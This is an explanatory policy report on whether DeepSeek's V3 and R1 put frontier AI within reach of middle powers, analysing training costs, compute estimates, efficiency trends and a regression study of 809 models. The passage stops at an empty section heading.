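# Did DeepSeek show that middle powers can build frontier AI?

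## What was claimed about DeepSeek, and what "within reach" can mean

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released V3, a large language model, and the next month it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. R1 did about as well on mathematics and coding tests as o1, a reasoning model from the American company OpenAI. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at just under $6 million. It released both as open-weight models, meaning that anyone could download their weights, the numbers learned in training, and run them. Investors were alarmed, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value.

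Until then, only a few very rich companies, most of them American, seemed able to build models at the frontier, meaning models as capable as the best in existence at a given date. DeepSeek was not as rich as those companies, and US export controls kept it from buying the best chips. Many people concluded that countries without vast computing power could now build frontier models too.

### The claim and the first doubts

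The Diplomat's *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment*, from January 2025, is one of the boldest published versions of that conclusion. The magazine argued that AI development was no longer limited to rich players with stockpiles of chips, and that "more small players and middle powers will be entering the fray" using the training methods DeepSeek had published. It reasoned that no laboratory could hold a lasting technical lead, because DeepSeek had caught up with the leading models within months. It also argued that better algorithms could overcome scaling laws, the measured patterns in how models improve as developers train them with more computing power.

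In The National's *Sovereign AI gets push it needs* (2025), Michael Wade of the business school IMD made a more modest prediction. He expected a push for national models and infrastructure, which governments call sovereign AI. The reasons were partly political, since states fear that a foreign supplier could cut them off, and open models give them something of their own to build on. "For smaller nations, this changes everything," Wade wrote, but he conceded that high-end chips depend on a supply chain running through the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and that few nations can copy the data centres of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. He expected cost and technical barriers to keep countries dependent on one another, despite their governments' talk of sovereignty.

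The think tank New America wrote in *DeepSeek’s Disruption* (2025) that the technology's "commanding heights may be more accessible than previously imagined", but only if others could replicate the approach. OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek of using its proprietary models, which suggests distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This gave reason to question how widely the approach could be replicated, because a developer who depends on distillation needs somebody else to build the stronger model first.

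In Australia, the United States Studies Centre doubted the larger claim from the start. It pointed out that many of DeepSeek's techniques were old, including the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on any given piece of text. It said that DeepSeek had used them unusually well, and that American laboratories would probably adopt many of them within weeks. It thought middle powers like Australia were still unlikely to produce the world's most capable models and would do better to build applications on top of them. The centre also noted that the belief in low barriers to entry was having effects, whether or not DeepSeek's cost figures were accurate. AI leaders in India were already suggesting that the country build its own foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products.

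### Who the middle powers are

"Middle power" has no settled definition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a long dispute among international relations scholars, who have classified states by military and material strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral bodies and how their own diplomats describe them. Writers on AI policy tend to mean the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. That usage leaves out countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting demanding AI rules, so Schwab and colleagues drop the wealth test. They define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that influences how others deploy and regulate AI but has no frontier developer of its own. A frontier developer, in their definition, is one that has trained a general-purpose model with more than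 10²⁶ operations, a threshold taken from a 2025 Californian law. As of July 2026, France and Canada were boundary cases, because France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere train and release general-purpose models but fall below the threshold on estimated compute.

In this report, a middle power is a state other than the United States and China that has enough wealth, talent or supply-chain position to matter in AI, but no developer at the frontier. A state that built a frontier model would no longer be a middle power under this definition, so the question is whether any current middle power could build one.

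### Three kinds of reach

The optimists and the doubters of early 2025 were partly talking about different things. In the weakest sense, a level of AI is within a country's reach if its developers can eventually train a model that matches a fixed standard, such as the best model of 2024. The cost of meeting that standard falls over time. Wade's national models require little more than this. A government that wants a chatbot in its own language, running on its own servers, may not care that better models exist elsewhere.

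In a more demanding sense, "within reach" means following the frontier at a steady lag. The lag is the time between the first model to reach a capability level and a follower's model that matches it. A developer has to produce a much better model every year just to stay twelve months behind.

The strongest sense of "within reach" is matching the frontier, which means releasing a model as good as any that exists that day. The Diplomat's claim that nobody can keep a technical lead suggests this sense, and the United States Studies Centre thought this ambition unrealistic for Australia.

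R1 alone was not enough to establish which of these DeepSeek had put within reach of others. A single model that arrives a few months late is equally consistent with a developer that is about to catch up, one that will stay a few months behind for years, and one that will never get so close again.

The distinction also matters for international agreements. In a compute-based nonproliferation bargain, states give up developing frontier AI in return for benefits such as access to other countries' models. The parties enforce the bargain by controlling AI chips or limiting the computing power anyone may use for training.

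### Compute, and what a training budget covers

Compute is the computing power that a developer uses to train or run AI. Running a finished model for its users is called inference. People count compute in chips, money or operations. The usual unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A large training run takes so many that the totals are usually written as powers of ten, and 10²⁶ FLOP is a hundred million billion billion operations.

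Most of the confusion over DeepSeek's $6 million comes from mixing up two kinds of budget. The figure covers only the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. It excludes the earlier experiments, the failed attempts, the staff and the purchase of the chips. New America mixed up the two budgets when it compared the $6 million with the hundreds of millions that American firms were spending on AI infrastructure.

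The two budgets differ widely and can move in opposite directions. The research institute Epoch AI has argued that OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But it thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop, counting experiments, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. To repeat a final run at its published price, a country would already need to know what the developer learned from its experiments.

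How good a model is depends on both compute and algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. If a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP this year, using methods four times as efficient as last year's, its effective compute in last year's terms is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model should be about as good as one that a rival trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year ago.

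### What efficiency does for a small developer and a large one

The 2025 claim was essentially about efficiency. Pilz, Heim and Brown had already worked out the consequences of rising efficiency more than a year earlier, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They started by observing that the cost of a given result keeps falling sharply. Training a program to sort ImageNet photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price.

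The fall comes from chips that deliver more operations per dollar and algorithms that need fewer operations for the same performance. In the paper's notation, an investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), where *f*ₕ represents the price performance of the hardware. That budget yields a performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *f*ₐ represents algorithmic efficiency, so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Both functions improve with time, so the same money buys a better model each year.

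Pilz and colleagues inferred two effects from this. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given sum of money buys more performance over time, for the richest developer as much as for anyone else.

An example with invented numbers shows both. A large investor spends $1 billion on each training run and a small investor spends $10 million. Every two years, better chips and algorithms cut the cost of training a given model to a tenth. In year 0, the large investor trains a model with a new capability.

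| Year | Cost of reaching the year-0 capability | Small investor's $10 million buys what in year 0 cost | Large investor's $1 billion buys what in year 0 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $10 million | $1 billion |
| 2 | $100 million | $100 million | $10 billion |
| 4 | $10 million | $1 billion | $100 billion |

In year 4 the small investor reaches that fixed capability level, which is the access effect. By then the large investor is training models that would have cost $100 billion at the start, which is the performance effect. As long as nothing else changes, the small investor stays four years behind and never matches the frontier.

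The follower's lag in this example equals the logarithm of the spending ratio divided by the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain. If the effective compute a dollar buys grew tenfold every year instead of every two, the lag would shrink from four years to two, but the large investor would still have a hundred times as much effective compute.

For a while, DeepSeek's methods may have been better than other developers'. If the small investor alone discovers a method that is ten times as efficient, the hundredfold gap in effective compute becomes tenfold, and the lag falls from four years to two. If the small investor then publishes the method, the large investor adopts it and the old gap returns. The Diplomat expected middle powers to rise by using the training strategies that DeepSeek had shared, but American laboratories could use them too, as the United States Studies Centre recognized.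 "Overcoming" scaling laws is a misleading phrase for the same reason. A better algorithm improves performance at every level of compute, so once everyone has it, whoever has the most compute is still ahead.

The basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays flat and that everyone has the same methods. Pilz and colleagues relaxed both assumptions, and in practice the changes mostly favoured the leaders. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million, and training GPT-4 three years later reportedly cost up to $100 million. If the large investor in the invented example raises its spending tenfold over the first four years while the small one's spending stays flat, the small investor needs until year 10 to match the large investor's model of year 4, a lag of six years. Leading companies also share fewer of their discoveries than they once did. OpenAI published the architecture and data of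 GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023.

Followers can catch up on a task that has a performance ceiling, because the leaders stop improving when they reach it. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and even a large budget now buys little advantage there. General-purpose AI may not have such a ceiling anywhere near the level of present models, and the authors gave no reason to think it does. Open weights also help followers. A country that downloads R1 has its capability without having trained anything, although it then depends on someone else to release the next model.

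Neither effect makes the spread of a fixed level of capability harmless. The paper predicted that dangerous capabilities, such as help with designing biological weapons, would appear first in the models of large compute investors and that many others would be able to afford them later. By then the leaders may have better models for defence, but attack may be easier than defence in some fields, such as biotechnology.

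### Where the frontier stands in late 2026

Companies seldom publish how much compute they use to train their models, so any figure for the largest training run is an estimate. Epoch AI's summary of its key findings lists the largest known run as Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a later, higher figure from the New York Times in October of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, some fifty million times what OpenAI used for its first GPT model in 2018. About 10²⁷ FLOP is the best current reference point, though undisclosed runs may be larger.

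Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. A follower whose methods improve as fast as the leaders' therefore has to multiply its own training compute by the same factor every year to keep its lag constant.

Not every frontier model needs a record amount of training compute. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the release also states that most of Anthropic's frontier models have used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the later stages of training, and that many have used considerably less. Another forum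 member replied that the statement covers most but not all of the 2026 Claude models, so the largest may well have used more. Still, many models from a leading laboratory seem to fall below the compute threshold that Schwab and colleagues use to recognise a frontier developer. The compute a developer uses per model is a weaker guide to the frontier than it seemed a year or two ago.

Yearly spending at the leading AI companies is now in the tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to a November entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in court that the company expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and he put its 2017 spending at about $30 million, according to Bloomberg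 Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026).

These sums pay for far more than training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides OpenAI's 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of the research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Comparing DeepSeek's $6 million with Anthropic's $40 billion would therefore be as wrong as comparing it with American infrastructure was in 2025. But a state that intends to stay at the frontier year after year also has to pay for experiments, and the research half of such a budget is still many billions of dollars.

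Data centres have grown to match. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle as the largest in operation, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computers. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle holds the equivalent of roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost about $35 billion, though a company need not use the whole site for one training run. Colossus 2 is second at about 946 megawatts, but the order could be wrong, since Epoch AI expects one in five of its estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

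Very little of this equipment is in middle powers. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so.

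## DeepSeek V3 and R1: what was built and what it took

DeepSeek disclosed much more about how it built V3 and R1 than OpenAI or Anthropic did about their models of the time. Outsiders can therefore check the $6 million cost figure and see much of what it leaves out.

### The reported cost

Of the two models, V3 took nearly all of the compute. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The H800 is a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with the American export rules of October 2022. It does arithmetic as fast as the H100 that American companies were using, but it exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The training text contained 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The cluster took 3.7 days to process each trillion, so the main run lasted just under two months.

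DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3's base model, the version that only predicts text. It applied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This first produced R1-Zero, which reasoned well but wrote answers that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek then used cleaned-up R1-Zero answers to begin a longer series of training stages that produced R1.

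DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 in January 2025. It first disclosed one later that year, in the supplement to the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature*, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the training at 147,000 GPU-hours on 512 H800 chips. A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour.

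| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: remaining training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
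| **R1 total, on top of V3** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The dollar amounts are GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said V3's total excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers change or remove one part of a design to see what it contributes. Allen told the US House science committee that hundreds of experiments came before the final run. Lawfare called the total a marginal cost because it also leaves out staff, chips and the data centre. R1's $294,000 excludes the cost of V3 and seems to exclude DeepSeek's earlier trials on a 30-billion-parameter model, which used older A100 chips.

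Outside estimates of DeepSeek's actual spending range from tens of millions of dollars for the V3 project to about $1.6 billion for all the company's servers. The first figure is the low end of the estimates in The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, and the second is from *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

### Checking the compute

Some people suspected in early 2025 that DeepSeek had hidden a much larger training run. A simple formula gives the compute needed to train V3 from its published design, so this suspicion can be checked.

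Training takes about 6 FLOP per token for each parameter, or learned number, that works on the token. Two of these are a multiplication and an addition as the token passes forward through the network. The other four go into the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameter. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion of them are active on any one token. The total is therefore:

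6 × (37 × 10⁹ parameters) × (14.8 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A second figure from DeepSeek is roughly the same. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts V3's training compute at 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations over the whole dataset. This is probably higher than the first figure because it also counts the operations that compare tokens with one another.

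The reported cluster could easily have done this much work, and there was no sign of a hidden larger run. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI calculated that an H800 can perform about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. At full speed, 2.664 million GPU-hours would yield about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, so DeepSeek needed about 23% of its chips' theoretical capacity. Erdil thought this utilization unimpressive and wrote that the real puzzle was why the run had been so expensive.

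V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ threshold for a frontier developer, and about a three-hundredth of the largest run reported in 2026. The best contemporary comparison is Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, because Meta published its figures too. Willison noted that Llama took 30.84 million GPU-hours, eleven times as many as V3, on about the same amount of text. V3 still did better in DeepSeek's tests. Comparisons with closed models are much less reliable. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored about as well as V3, took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it inferred that number partly from the model's benchmark scores, so using the estimate to judge how much performance Anthropic got from its compute would be circular.

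Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that of OpenAI's o1 at 4 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI calls the o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate". It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the reasoning training. If either assumption is wrong, the tenfold gap could be much larger or smaller.

The R1 figure is more reliable, though probably a little high. It roughly equals the compute for V3's main run plus Erdil's early estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1's reinforcement learning. Erdil had to guess how many answers the model wrote at each training step, and used the 1,024 questions with 64 answers each from an earlier DeepSeek paper. Guo and colleagues later disclosed that R1 used 32 questions with 16 answers each. R1's further training took about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3, so the total is probably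 less than 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### How the savings work

The largest saving in training came from the mixture-of-experts design. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, plus one shared expert that handles every token. A router scores the 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by score. V3 therefore has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters on every token and needs 2,448 billion operations per token, about ten times as many as V3.

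This only works well if the router spreads tokens evenly across the experts. When it keeps choosing the same few, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead relied mainly on adding a small adjustable number to each expert's score, which it lowered when the expert was overloaded and raised when the expert was underused.

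V3 compresses its attention memory, which helps mostly when running the model. As a language model writes, it refers back to every earlier token using lists of numbers called keys and values, which it keeps in the chip's memory. V3 instead stores one short list per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it, a method DeepSeek calls multi-head latent attention. This takes about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, so a text of 100,000 tokens takes up about 7 gigabytes instead of 52. The method requires some extra arithmetic. The memory saving also helped in training R1, because much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating long answers.

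DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, where 16 bits had been common. This halves the memory the numbers take up and in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits can represent only 256 values, so if a developer scales a whole table of numbers to fit that range, one unusually large entry pushes all the small ones towards zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, 128 at a time for the signals passing through the network, so that an outlier affected only its own group. It also moved running sums into a more precise format at short intervals and kept the most sensitive parts of the model out of 8-bit arithmetic. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit arithmetic. According to Patel and colleagues, the leading American laboratories had already been training in 8-bit for some time.

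R1 saved memory and computation mainly in the reinforcement learning. The standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, called the value model, alongside the main model. The value model predicts from a partial answer how well the full answer will turn out, and the training rewards whatever does better than predicted. The value model is usually about as large as the main model, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. It also predicts poorly during long reasoning, because the main model may change approach partway through an answer, and the early part is then a poor guide to the end.

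DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), does without the value model. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and simple rules assign each a reward *r*, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running the code. The training then calculates an advantage *A* for each answer *i*:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

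Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones and less likely to write answers like the wrong ones.

With this method, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But GRPO does not seem to produce much better models than PPO. When Guo and colleagues compared the two on a small model, PPO nearly matched GRPO once they had tuned it carefully, though GRPO needed less tuning and no second network.

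The formula also shows why R1 depended on V3. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. A weak base model would get all 16 answers wrong on most hard questions. Erdil thought most of the difficulty in making R1 was having a base model as good and cheap as V3.

### Whether V3 and R1 beat the trend

In *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition*, published by Just Security in February 2025, Pilz and Heim argued that V3 was roughly what one should have expected. They wrote that better algorithms alone typically halve training costs every eight months, and that better hardware reduces them further. On that trend, the final training run for a model at the level of GPT-4 should have cost about $3 million by then, and DeepSeek had spent nearly twice that.

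They did not show their calculation, and a rough check gives a higher number. A cost that halves every eight months would have fallen about sixfold between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and V3's in December 2024, taking the $100 million reported for GPT-4 down to about $16 million. Reaching $3 million would also require computing to have become about five times cheaper, or GPT-4's final run to have cost much less than $100 million. The second is quite possible, since Pilz and Heim suspected that such figures from American executives include hardware, staff and research.

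V3 was also better than GPT-4, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024, may be a fairer comparison. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that it cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, and costs fall fourfold a year, an estimate that Patel and colleagues cite, an equally good model should have cost about $15 million six months later. If costs fall tenfold a year, as Amodei believes, it should have cost about $9 million. By this reckoning V3 was ahead of the trend by a factor of two or three, far less than the eighteenfold difference between its training cost and GPT-4's.

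Experts did not think DeepSeek had overtaken the Americans in efficiency. Erdil's best guess was that it remained about six months behind them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said Chinese developers needed four times the compute for comparable results, with a factor of two coming from their training methods and another factor of two from getting less out of the same data. Heim and Huang quoted him in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

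R1 is harder to dismiss than V3 because DeepSeek built it within months of OpenAI announcing o1, an entirely new kind of model, in September 2024. DeepSeek published benchmark results for a preview of R1 in November and released the full model in January. The full model scored 79.8% on the AIME to o1's 79.2%, but only 30% to o1's 47% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. DeepSeek listed scores for both models on 11 benchmarks, and o1 won on 6 of them. Pilz and Heim allowed that R1 "might be different" from V3, and that DeepSeek might lead in the efficiency of reasoning, since it charged about 4% of o1's price. Erdil attributed most of the price difference to OpenAI's profit margins.

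Patel and colleagues thought R1 came so quickly because the method was new and small amounts of compute still brought large gains. They expected followers to take longer once the leaders had scaled it up. They also suspected that DeepSeek had kept quiet about R1's compute because it had used a lot. The later disclosure counts against this, at least for the final runs. Their main explanation holds up better, because other companies also followed quickly. Google had released a reasoning model a month before R1, and *Keeping up with the GPTs* relays a secondhand account that Anthropic reproduced the idea about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. R1's speed therefore reflects how easily the method spread as much as it reflects DeepSeek's ability. It is still good evidence that a company with a strong base model can sometimes match a new capability within months, using very little extra compute.

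### What a middle power would have to reproduce

The cluster for the final run is the easiest part. At $2 per GPU-hour, renting 2,048 H800s for a year would cost about $36 million, which many governments could afford. The site at New Carlisle has more than 300 times as much computing power as that cluster.

But DeepSeek had many more chips than it used for V3. Its parent company, High-Flyer, bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the export controls. Patel and colleagues believed the two companies shared around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation by 2025, including weaker versions made for China. Heim and Huang argued that DeepSeek may have needed a large stock of chips to learn by trial and error how to manage with fewer. Liang said the problem was the chip embargo and had never been money. A middle power that can buy Nvidia's best chips would be better supplied than DeepSeek if it paid for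 enough of them.

The earlier experiments are a larger expense, and DeepSeek's papers give some idea of their size. To test 8-bit arithmetic, DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each and compared the results with 16-bit training. The larger model was similar to V3's predecessor, V2, which takes 155 billion operations per token to train. Training it in both formats to answer this one design question would have taken about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, close to a tenth of V3's main run. Compressed attention, which first appeared in V2 in May 2024, took several months to develop, according to Patel and colleagues.

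A newcomer would not have to rediscover the methods DeepSeek published, but it would still have to make them work on its own chips and data, and to find whatever methods come next. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that could read everything DeepSeek published, still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs*. A country could also download V3's base model and add only the reinforcement learning, for a few hundred thousand dollars of compute, but it would depend on others for the next base model.

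DeepSeek's team was small, at about 150 people, but unusually skilled. V3 spreads its experts over 64 chips, so tokens constantly have to move between chips, and the H800 is slow at transferring data this way. Erdil estimated that one part of that traffic could have taken 11 days if it had all gone over the slower of the cluster's two networks. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own training software, which moves data while the chips are calculating, and limited each token to four of the cluster's eight-chip servers. They also customized low-level instructions for the chips. DeepSeek hired only in China and allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million a year. A middle power would have to find such people at home or outbid the American laboratories for them.

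Finally, DeepSeek had stronger models to learn from. OpenAI had shown with o1 that training a model to reason at length was worth trying. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have gained knowledge from them indirectly. They said DeepSeek had not deliberately included such text in the last phase of the main run, but Patel and colleagues believed that some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models. How much this helped is unclear. A middle power that only wants to follow the frontier will have the same kind of help as long as the leaders keep releasing their models, but one that wants to match the frontier would have no stronger model to learn from.

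## Studies of how much scale and efficiency each contribute

V3 and R1 are two models from one unusually skilled company. What another country could expect for its money depends partly on how much a model's performance usually comes from compute and how much from better methods. Two MIT studies, both involving the computer scientist Neil Thompson, come closest to answering this. One compares hundreds of released models statistically, and the other trains very small models from scratch to measure how much individual inventions contribute.

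### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, gathered data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they had an estimate of its training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They fitted a single equation to all of the models:

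ln(*y*ᵢ / (1 − *y*ᵢ)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀(*c*ᵢ) + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ

*y* is the score of model *i*, corrected for lucky guesses. The left side is the log-odds of a right answer, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where further points are harder to gain. *c* is training compute. The period term δ is the same for every model released in the same period, so it captures progress that all developers share. The developer term ν is the same for every model from one company, so it captures whatever that company does better than others, its "secret sauce". The last term, ε, covers the rest, such as a model's specialization or luck.

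The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. That would raise a model from 30% to about 49%, or from 85% to about 93%.

The equation also converts every other advantage into compute. If better methods add δ to the log-odds, a developer without them would need 10^(δ/β) times as much compute for the same score. Shared progress added 0.69 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. Since 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5, a developer in the last period needed about an eighth as much compute as one in the first period to get the same score.

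Differences between companies were larger. Small developers would have needed 60 times as much compute to match Microsoft's results. For DeepSeek, the factor was 2.3, the lowest of the ten large developers that Mertens and colleagues singled out, with a margin of error from roughly 0.6 to 8. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After accounting for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

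Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and nearly half is specific to individual models. But compute accounts for 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, and 88% of that of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model of the last. The table breaks down the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, and does the same for the smallest models from large developers that could pass a low fixed threshold of 15%.

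| Change in log-odds due to | Best model: Llama 2 70B (30%) to GPT-4.5 (85%) | Smallest model above 15%: Google's Flan-UL2 (17%) to Nvidia's Minitron 4B (18%) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| **Total** | **+2.5** | **+0.1** |

The growth in compute was more than enough to account for all of the improvement at the frontier. By the study's figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and it did worse than that compute would predict. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell 50-fold, with shared progress and developers' own methods contributing about equally. When the study included small developers, the fall was close to 8,000-fold.

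### Weak points in the compute figures

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an estimate of 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP from the website LifeArchitect. This is almost certainly too high, since it is about four times the largest run reported in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Even if OpenAI had used the most chips for the longest time, at the full theoretical speed that Erdil assumed for DeepSeek's chips, the total would be only about half LifeArchitect's figure, and V3's run reached just 23% of that speed. A total of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would fit the evidence better. Putting that number into the equation cuts the contribution of compute from 2.9 to 1.9, out of a total improvement of 2.5, so compute would still be the largest factor but would no longer explain the whole improvement.

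Mertens and colleagues knew these estimates were uncertain, so they repeated the analysis without them. DeepSeek V3 was then the best remaining model, and they concluded that compute still dominated. But they put V3's training compute at 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, 18 times the 3.3 × 10²⁴ that follows from its published design. They seem to have counted all of its parameters, not only the active ones.

With the corrected, lower compute figure, V3 used about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B and scored 73% to Llama's 30%. That is a rise of 1.8 in log-odds, but the extra compute should add only about 0.5. Most of V3's improvement over Llama 2 therefore came from better methods and data, and DeepSeek's real advantage over small developers is probably well above 2.3. These numbers are rough, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model in the dataset would also change the equation.

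The 50-fold fall at the low mark has a different problem, because the compute listed for Nvidia's Minitron 4B seems to leave out the larger model it was made from. Nvidia cut down that larger model and then trained the result to imitate the original. The listed compute, 10²¹·⁴ FLOP, is enough to train a model of Minitron's size on only about 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that estimates of efficiency often leave out the compute used for the stronger model in this way.

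The 7.5-fold figure for shared progress is also less reliable than it looks. The study's estimate for the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, was already slightly higher than its estimate for the last period. Taken literally, these estimates mean that the industry made no shared progress after the middle of 2024, which is hard to believe. A second test, on difficult mathematics problems, gave a factor of 11, and compute was still the main driver at the frontier.

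The main analysis leaves out reasoning models because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they use while answering, so the study covers V3 but not R1. Adding ten reasoning models, including o1, made frontier progress appear less dependent on compute, though compute remained the largest factor. The data end in March 2025, before GPT-5, whose final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* predicted that OpenAI would return to larger runs once it learned how to scale up the later stages of training. The figure reported for GPT-6 Astra suggests that it did.

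### The search for a 22,000-fold gain

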